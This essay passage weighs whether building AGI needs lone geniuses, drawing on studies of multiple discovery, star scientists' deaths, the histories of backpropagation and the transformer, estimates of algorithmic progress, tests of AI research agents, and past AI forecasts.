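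How long a discovery is delayed depends on how soon someone else would make it, and Clancy gives a rough way to estimate this. If a scientist drops an idea and someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of publishing it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the idea is important enough to raise the annual chance to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science depend little on any one scientist, but smaller ones often do.

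The Cold War provides a partial test of whether breakthroughs depend on exceptional people, since it kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely apart for decades. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built fields that had few counterparts in the United States. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Capable people can evidently miss ideas for a generation, even when others are using them elsewhere.

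Ideas whose importance nobody recognises beforehand are the most likely to be missed, because few people pursue them. This supports the difficulty objection better than any general appeal to genius. AGI's importance is obvious, so thousands of researchers are looking for ways to build it, but the decisive idea might come from work in mathematics or neuroscience that looks irrelevant. Potter thinks the danger is small, because his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later, and the overall rate of multiple independent invention is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he didn't calculate a separate rate for those inventions.

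### Apples picked blindfold

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that multiples might be a matter of chance. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If an average of λ people reach for each apple, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for is close to the Poisson distribution,

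P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!,

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 1, about 184 of the thousand apples attract two hands, 61 attract three and 15 attract four. Merton's collection of multiples had 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four.

The psychologist Dean Simonton, who summarises his studies in *Abstracts 1-199*, tested the idea further. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's collection and the list by Ogburn and Thomas. A year later he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, the theory that discoveries arise from the conditions of their time came second, and genius came last. In a later book he combined the explanations, treating chance as the main cause and genius as something that improves the odds.

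The potential discoveries that nobody makes matter most for the difficulty objection. With λ = 1, 37 per cent of potential discoveries (e^(−1)) go unmade in the period, another 37 per cent have one discoverer, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more. So 42 per cent of the discoveries that people do make are multiples. Multiples can therefore be common even when many potential discoveries are missed. The table gives the same calculation for other values of λ.

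| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Share of potential discoveries missed | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent corresponds to the first row, where 94 per cent of potential discoveries go unmade. Potter's 38 per cent corresponds to an average of about 0.9, at which 41 per cent go unmade. On either figure, progress looks much less inevitable than Ogburn and Thomas suggested.

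These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and nobody can check them directly because unmade discoveries leave no record. The model treats every potential discovery as equally likely, which Hill and Stein's data contradict. Suppose instead that one potential discovery in 2,000 is important enough to have an average of three discoverers, while the others average 0.03 each. About 3 per cent of the discoveries made will still be multiples, and 97 per cent of potential discoveries will still go unmade, but the important one will have only a 5 per cent chance of going unmade.

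The model also assumes that people work independently and keep working after someone else succeeds. Computer simulations in which scientists hear about one another's successes and failures produce the same pattern of pairs and triplets as the simple model, but imply different numbers of missed discoveries. A good fit to Merton's data therefore can't show which number is right.

Finally, a discovery "missed" in one period may be made in a later one. If λ is 1 for each period, the chance that a discovery is still unmade after three periods is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. If λ is 0.06, the chance is 84 per cent. A critic who uses the model to argue that AGI is too hard to build needs to show that the ideas it requires have a low λ and that λ isn't rising.

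### When star scientists disappear

Deaths and dismissals provide more direct evidence of what happens when a field loses its best people. In the 2010 paper "Superstar Extinction", Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

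In a 2019 paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen followed the small specialities in which 452 stars had worked before they died. After the deaths, the stars' former collaborators published less in these areas, as the earlier study would suggest. But people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these papers drew on ideas from outside the speciality. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive.

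A star can thus be very productive and still hold back other people's approaches. The studies are weaker evidence on whether someone else could have made the star's original breakthrough, because nearly all these scientists had made their names before they died. When Einstein died in 1955, physicists already had relativity, and nobody has data on what would have happened if he had died in 1904, before he published it.

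The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics in April 1933. German universities lost about 18 per cent of their mathematicians overall, but Göttingen lost more than half and many departments lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used this variation to compare departments that had similar prospects before 1933.

Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse if their department had lost its best professors, and that fewer of them became professors themselves. But in a 2012 paper on physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no fall in the output of the colleagues who stayed, even when the people dismissed were outstanding. In 2016 he compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations before 1945, four times the effect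 of losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later, partly because outstanding scientists had attracted other good ones.

The world as a whole may have lost much less than these departments did, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American inventors' patents rose by 31 per cent in the refugees' areas of chemistry, compared with areas in which other German chemists worked. A country or a company can suffer permanently from losing its best people while the field carries on elsewhere, but the difficulty objection depends on a loss to the whole field.

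### Who made AI's main advances

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, is one of the most important discoveries in AI, and researchers made it several times. It has roots in work on rocket control by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published an efficient general version in his master's thesis in 1970 but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the method in a Harvard thesis in 1974 and later applied it to networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that networks trained this way could learn useful internal representations, and most researchers heard of the method from them.

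No single person was necessary for backpropagation. For at least twelve years after Werbos's thesis, the method was held back by limited interest in neural networks and by computers too slow to show what it could do. Babbage's successors neglected the electrical relay in much the same way. The idea of backpropagation was already available in a library, though a genius might have shortened the delay by persuading people sooner.

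The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, had a shorter history. In 2014 the best neural translation programs compressed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, worked with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio on a program that could refer back to every word of the original. For each word it was about to write, the program scored the original words for relevance and turned the scores into weights. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, which comes to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then used these weights to average the information it had stored about each original word. This method became known as attention. Within two months, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Facebook had published programs that used related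 methods to search a memory.

These translators still processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. In 2016 a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit used attention to compare pairs of sentences without processing the words in sequence. Uszkoreit then proposed replacing the sequential part of a translator with attention between the words of a sentence. Eight people at Google built this design, which they called the transformer, and published it in June 2017 as "Attention Is All You Need". They stated that all eight had contributed equally and listed what each had done. Noam Shazeer, for example, had proposed running several attention calculations side by side. A month earlier a Facebook team had published a fast translator that removed the sequential step by a different method.

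Nobody can test what would have happened in 2017 without these eight people. But the two companies were trying to solve the same problem at the same time, and most of the parts had already been published, so a delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades. The way the group divided the work also fits Merton's idea that several good researchers can together achieve what one genius could.

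A more recent case suggests that rivals can catch up even faster when they know that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, but did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each released a similarly trained model and described its method. OpenAI had already shown that the approach was worth trying, so the three models were not independent discoveries, but the Chinese teams made it work without OpenAI's researchers.

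These examples have the same bias as Merton's collection, because a history of AI can't include ideas that nobody has had. They show that advances in AI so far did not depend on a lone genius. A critic can reply that those were the easier ideas, and that the remaining ones are like general relativity, which Einstein worked on for eight years with few serious competitors. But the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind him by November 1915, although he had learned of the problem from Einstein's lectures.

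### What a $250 million salary proves

Companies now pay leading AI researchers as if they were very hard to replace. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI, mainly to get back Shazeer, who had co-founded the company. The New York Times reported in the summer of 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

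Such offers are good evidence that employers see large differences between researchers, but poor evidence that the field would stall without its top researchers. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing. A researcher whose ideas make that computing 1 per cent more efficient saves it $500 million a year, so $250 million over four years is a bargain. The offer would still make sense if twenty other people could have had the same ideas, as long as they worked for competitors or would have needed another year.

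Companies also pay for scarce knowledge that comes from where someone has worked rather than from brilliance. Only a few laboratories can afford the largest training runs, so few people have managed one, and someone who has just left a competitor knows which experiments failed there. When several companies bid for the same person, the winner is often the one that has overestimated her most.

Hiring also spreads ideas. If researchers move between OpenAI, Google and Meta every few years, similar advances at these companies are less independent than they look, as with the engineers Kang and Bekkers studied. But this movement makes the field less dependent on any one person, because her colleagues take what they learned from her to other companies.

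### Talent that nobody finds

Studies of who becomes an inventor suggest that circumstances affect the supply of exceptional people, which McCarthy's joke about needing 1.7 Einsteins treats as fixed by nature. In "Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax returns. Children of parents in the top 1 per cent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in maths scores at about the age of eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Growing up near inventors made a child more likely to become one, often in the same field. Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich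 families.

Most patents are not great discoveries, so Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé studied people with rarer ability. They followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for each country's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants with higher scores later published more and were cited more, so the competition does identify talent. But contestants from low-income countries published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same scores. Many of them did not become research mathematicians. Some presumably used their talent well in other careers, but it was not available to mathematics.

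The Poisson model gives a rough estimate of what a larger supply of people could do. If four times as many people were in a position to have a given idea, and each was as likely to have it as before, λ would rise fourfold. For ideas with an average of 1, the share missed would fall from 37 to 2 per cent. For those with an average of 0.06, it would fall only from 94 to 79 per cent. Even so, an idea that now occurs to someone about once a century would occur about every 25 years.

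## Is research getting harder, and can machines supply the ideas?

More talented people will find an idea sooner only if ideas don't get harder to find in the meantime. In most fields economists have measured, ideas do get harder to find, and progress has kept its pace only because the number of researchers kept growing. AI's research effort has been growing much too fast to keep up that pace for long, unless machines can do some of the research.

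### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. The industry therefore had to double its research effort about every ten years over some four decades.

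The same pattern appears outside the chip industry. Chicago Booth, a business school, reports that research productivity fell by 9 per cent a year across 15,000 American companies, which would need 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to grow at the same rate. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes a passage from the study saying that research productivity halves every 13 years in the American economy as a whole. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, explains that the study was meant to test models of economic growth in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. The data do not fit those models.

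These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling the count of a chip with 50 billion means adding 50 billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. It isn't obvious which measure is right for AI, because nobody knows how many doublings of any quantity separate present systems from AGI.

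Moore's law also gives a rough idea of what happens when research effort stops growing. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and that research productivity halves with every five doublings of chip density. If the number of researchers stays constant, density after t years is (1 + 0.069t)⁵ times its starting value.

| Years | Density if effort doubles every ten years | Density if effort stays constant | Doubling time by then, at constant effort |
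|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 times | 14 times | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 77 times | 4.8 years |
| 30 | 32,768 times | 277 times | 6.2 years |

If research effort stays constant instead of growing, progress slows but doesn't stop. A goal 15 doublings away then takes about a century rather than 30 years. Falling research productivity is therefore a good reason to expect superhuman machine intelligence later than a simple extrapolation suggests, but it gives little reason to think that humans can't build it.

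Effort in AI has grown far faster than effort in chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and tripled that number every year would need 59 million after ten years.

### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling productivity is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that inventors respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly. Each can then do less alone, so they rely more on teams. Jones drew six predictions from this theory and found that data on individual inventors agreed with all of them.

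Great discoverers have also become older. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) reprints the abstract of another paper by Jones, who found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by six years over the twentieth century. They started later and did not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age. Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity. If someone of equal ability now needs until 32 to learn existing knowledge, she spends some of her best years studying instead of making discoveries.

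The burden of knowledge should worry anyone waiting for a lone genius, but it doesn't always grow, because a new method can make old knowledge unnecessary. Someone building a translation program with a transformer can skip learning about decades of work on hand-written grammar rules. This may be partly why people as young as the 24-year-old whom Meta tried to hire can reach the front of AI research.

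### A dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. They had analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index that looks at what later authors cite. In its simplest form the index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

Here i is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that consolidates them scores close to −1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average D for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

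Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that much of this fall comes from gaps in the database. If the database holds no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as somebody cites it. Such gaps are more common among older papers. For example, if papers with recorded references always average 0.02, and the share with missing references falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the overall average drops from 0.118 to 0.030, a fall of three-quarters, even though research has not changed.

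Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a substantial decline remains when they use their critics' dataset and index and leave out every paper without references. They add that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some without using citations. So the decline is probably real, though its size is much less certain than the original figures suggested.

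Even the original figures support the difficulty objection less than the headlines implied. Park and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed roughly constant, while the number of other papers grew. More minor papers don't hurt a field that needs one great idea, unless they make that idea harder to notice.

### The bitter lesson

AI could escape some of these problems if it depended less on ideas than other fields do. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that seventy years of AI research suggest that it does. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of things like chess strategy or the structure of speech into programs. This helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook them. Sutton named two such methods,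 search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would like their own understanding to count for more.

If Sutton is right, the field doesn't need McCarthy's Einsteins to explain how thinking works. But somebody still has to find methods that improve substantially with more computing power, and many methods hardly improve. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every continuation needs about 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. With a million times the computation, it can look only about four moves further. With alpha-beta pruning, a technique for skipping continuations that cannot affect the choice of move, the same increase can add nearly eight moves, and the benefit of pruning grows as computing power increases.

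Sutton also chose his examples, and he didn't count the cases where more computing power achieved little. He doesn't treat large language models as clear support for his view, either. In a 2025 interview he pointed out that they absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text, and suggested that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake them in turn.

### How much comes from better methods

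Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same performance with less compute, the computation used for training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar figure for image recognition, a halving every nine months. Developers also used far more compute over the same years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year.

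Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, into a single scale of capability, C. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute alone would have produced the same gain if F had grown by a factor of

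e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9,

so algorithmic progress was roughly sixfold a year.

The answer is very sensitive to k. One of Meta's three model families gave a k of 0.12 and another 0.20. Allowing for such uncertainty, Ho and colleagues find that the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates between 3 and 60. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of all progress by the central estimate, and for between about a fifth and nine-tenths by the extreme ones.

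*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a figure near the bottom of that range. It finds that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers share improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Measured in doublings, the shared methods account for about 19 per cent of the combined growth in compute and efficiency. But some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same capability, so a good deal of ingenuity may lie in methods that companies keep secret.

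### Two ideas that needed scale

These estimates assume that an improvement is worth the same at any scale, which may not be true. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had attributed to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also measured the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying all the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

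Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest standard of prediction to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early transformer gave a gain of about 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold came from a correction in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. The transformer alone makes up 72 per cent, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed about 20 per cent to it.

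The new figures come from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and the extrapolation to models thousands of times larger could easily be inaccurate. They also leave out everything since 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. Still, if they are roughly right, they support the critics who expect progress to depend on a few big ideas. But neither idea came from a lone genius. A team developed the transformer, and the 2022 correction was a better measurement, like the Wrights' new value for Smeaton's coefficient.

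Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from growth in compute rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same refinement. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, because nobody has had a new idea. Conversely, a small experiment can miss a good idea whose advantage appears only at large scale.

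Ideas and compute therefore can't fully replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until T rises too.

### An eighty-year-old conjecture

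The difficulty objection concerns what humans can invent, so it is weaker if machines can invent things too. The most impressive evidence that they can comes from mathematics. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the answer is five of the six pairs, achieved by placing the points at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, the best known arrangements were based on square grids, which produce only slightly more than n such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs would stay below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1, once n was large enough.

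In May 2026 an AI system disproved this unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians had known of the problem for eighty years and many had worked on it, so the missing step was hard to find. The result appears to be a counterexample to the view that new ideas can come only from human minds.

The case is a limited precedent for AI research. Erdős had stated the question exactly, and mathematicians can check a proposed answer line by line. A researcher trying to build a more general intelligence has to decide what to ask, and often can't tell whether an answer is right without an expensive experiment. One famous success is also weak evidence of how often such systems fail on comparable problems.

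### What the companies report

AI companies say that their own systems already speed up their research a great deal. These figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't check most of them. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
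- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project, the same model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

Only the third figure has much to do with ideas. Lines of code measure the amount of code written more than discovery, and a larger share of compute measures spending, although companies presumably wouldn't spend more without getting something in return. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then,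 but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more direct test. They obtained two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a long series of steps by itself. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

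The agents did all the engineering without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Conferences reject most human papers too, so rejection alone would mean little, but these marks are low. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agents' mistakes are more informative than their marks. They proposed lines of research close to those the human authors had followed, and originality was among their better scores, with one paper getting 3 out of 4. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They submitted drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished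 with hours to spare and more than half the money unspent. The agents seem to have lacked judgement rather than ideas, as they couldn't tell when a result was good enough or when to start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions, and after months of work on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since. The experiment is still better evidence about research than a count of merged code, because experts who understood the question in detail judged the finished work.

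### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI improves AI research, the resulting systems could improve it further, and progress might speed up even with a fixed number of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. They multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
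2. the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks
3. the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

They use 1 for the return to research, assuming that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year. This return is much lower than under Moore's law, where each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. In the simplest version of the model, if effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise only 12-fold in the next ten years instead of 59,000-fold. Data on past models give about 6.5 for the third quantity. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

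To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain, although they think it is probably too high. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

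That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes it look, because it depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The table repeats the calculation for three published estimates, again assuming that research effort triples each year. It also includes a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Strength of the loop if AI doubles productivity | Strength of the loop if AI quadruples it |
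|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With tenfold progress and a fourfold gain, the loop would already sustain itself. But both figures are at the optimistic end, and high estimates of algorithmic progress often assume that compute adds less to capability, which would also lower the 6.5. The loop therefore probably doesn't sustain itself yet, though the data can't rule out that it does.

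A loop that falls short of 1 still adds to progress as long as companies keep buying chips and hiring people. If a loop does exceed 1, it may not stay above it for long. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which takes half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one step and left the other unchanged, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect machines to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and perhaps much less with major breakthroughs. Agents that can do a week's engineering but abandon their best ideas after ten hours would leave major breakthroughs to people.

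## What the history of AI itself shows

AI researchers and their critics have been making predictions since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The early enthusiasts expected far too much too soon. Several leading critics were also wrong, mostly because they assumed that since the methods of their day had failed, no method on a digital computer would work.

### Ten years to the chess championship

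In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months working out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer, which was bold but not a forecast of AGI. They were more wrong about the main obstacle than about the timetable. They acknowledged that computers might be too slow and small to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines. The IBM 701, which one of them had helped to design, held about 74,000 bits in its main memory. The largest of the small networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, with 29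 million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, would fill that memory more than 6,000 times.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, went much further in a talk that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They announced that machines could already think, learn and create. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk and notes that the chess prediction took forty years to come true, during which computers became vastly more powerful.

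The table shows how some well-known forecasts with deadlines turned out. Herbert Gelernter, the least famous of the forecasters, had written a program at IBM that proved theorems in school geometry.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of typed conversation, a questioner would mistake a machine for a person at least 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | A language model managed 73 per cent in a 2025 experiment |
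| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | Someone would build a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Nobody did |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | None did |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines would be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | They could not |
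| Minsky, 1967 | Researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI | "Within a generation" | They had not by 2000 |

Some of these forecasts sound worse out of context. Muehlhauser points out that Simon's 1960 line comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, and doubts that Simon had general intelligence in mind. But the context excuses Simon less than this suggests, because he argued that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, and this can hold even if machines are better at every job.

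Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, is easier to forgive. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable. It got Turing's first name wrong and described a robot as able to explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Forecasters also moved their dates later. By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was some fifteen years later than in his first guess, made eleven years earlier.

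The chess forecast failed for a reason that matters to the difficulty objection. Muehlhauser quotes two historians of the period who recalled that the young researchers expected that understanding good chess would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, and its win brought researchers little closer to a machine that could hold a conversation. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) quotes a late-1990s interview in which Minsky said the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

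### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus anticipated much of this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND that described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Simon and Newell's chess program, for example, lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, after researchers solved the easy problems and mistook the hard ones for minor details.

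Dreyfus thought the pattern arose because programs lacked three human abilities. People are dimly aware of a whole scene and notice which part deserves attention. They can tell what is essential to a problem from what is incidental. And they tolerate ambiguity, making a word or an idea only as precise as the situation requires. A chess player can judge whether her king is in danger without first defining "danger", but a program needs a definition. If the definition ignores most of the board, the program plays crudely. If it takes everything into account, the program has to judge the rest of the position before it can judge the danger, and has to judge the danger before it can judge the rest of the position.

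From this he inferred what computers could do, and he expected progress in simple formal tasks such as draughts. He thought chess and Go were amenable to computers "to only a small extent", while riddles, natural language and the recognition of varied patterns were "totally intractable". He concluded that "the boundary is near".

Dreyfus was right about draughts. American Scientist reports that a program called Chinook became champion in 1994, and that its makers announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. They had worked out the result of almost 40 trillion endgame positions. Programs later passed his other limits one at a time. Chess programs escaped the circle by combining a crude definition of danger with an enormous search. Translation programs of the 2000s ignored grammar and meaning and counted which words appeared together in matching French and English documents.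 Google's program translated the French proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide* as "A scalded cat fears cold water", which would get full marks in a school test. Translation programs based on neural networks have since become much better.

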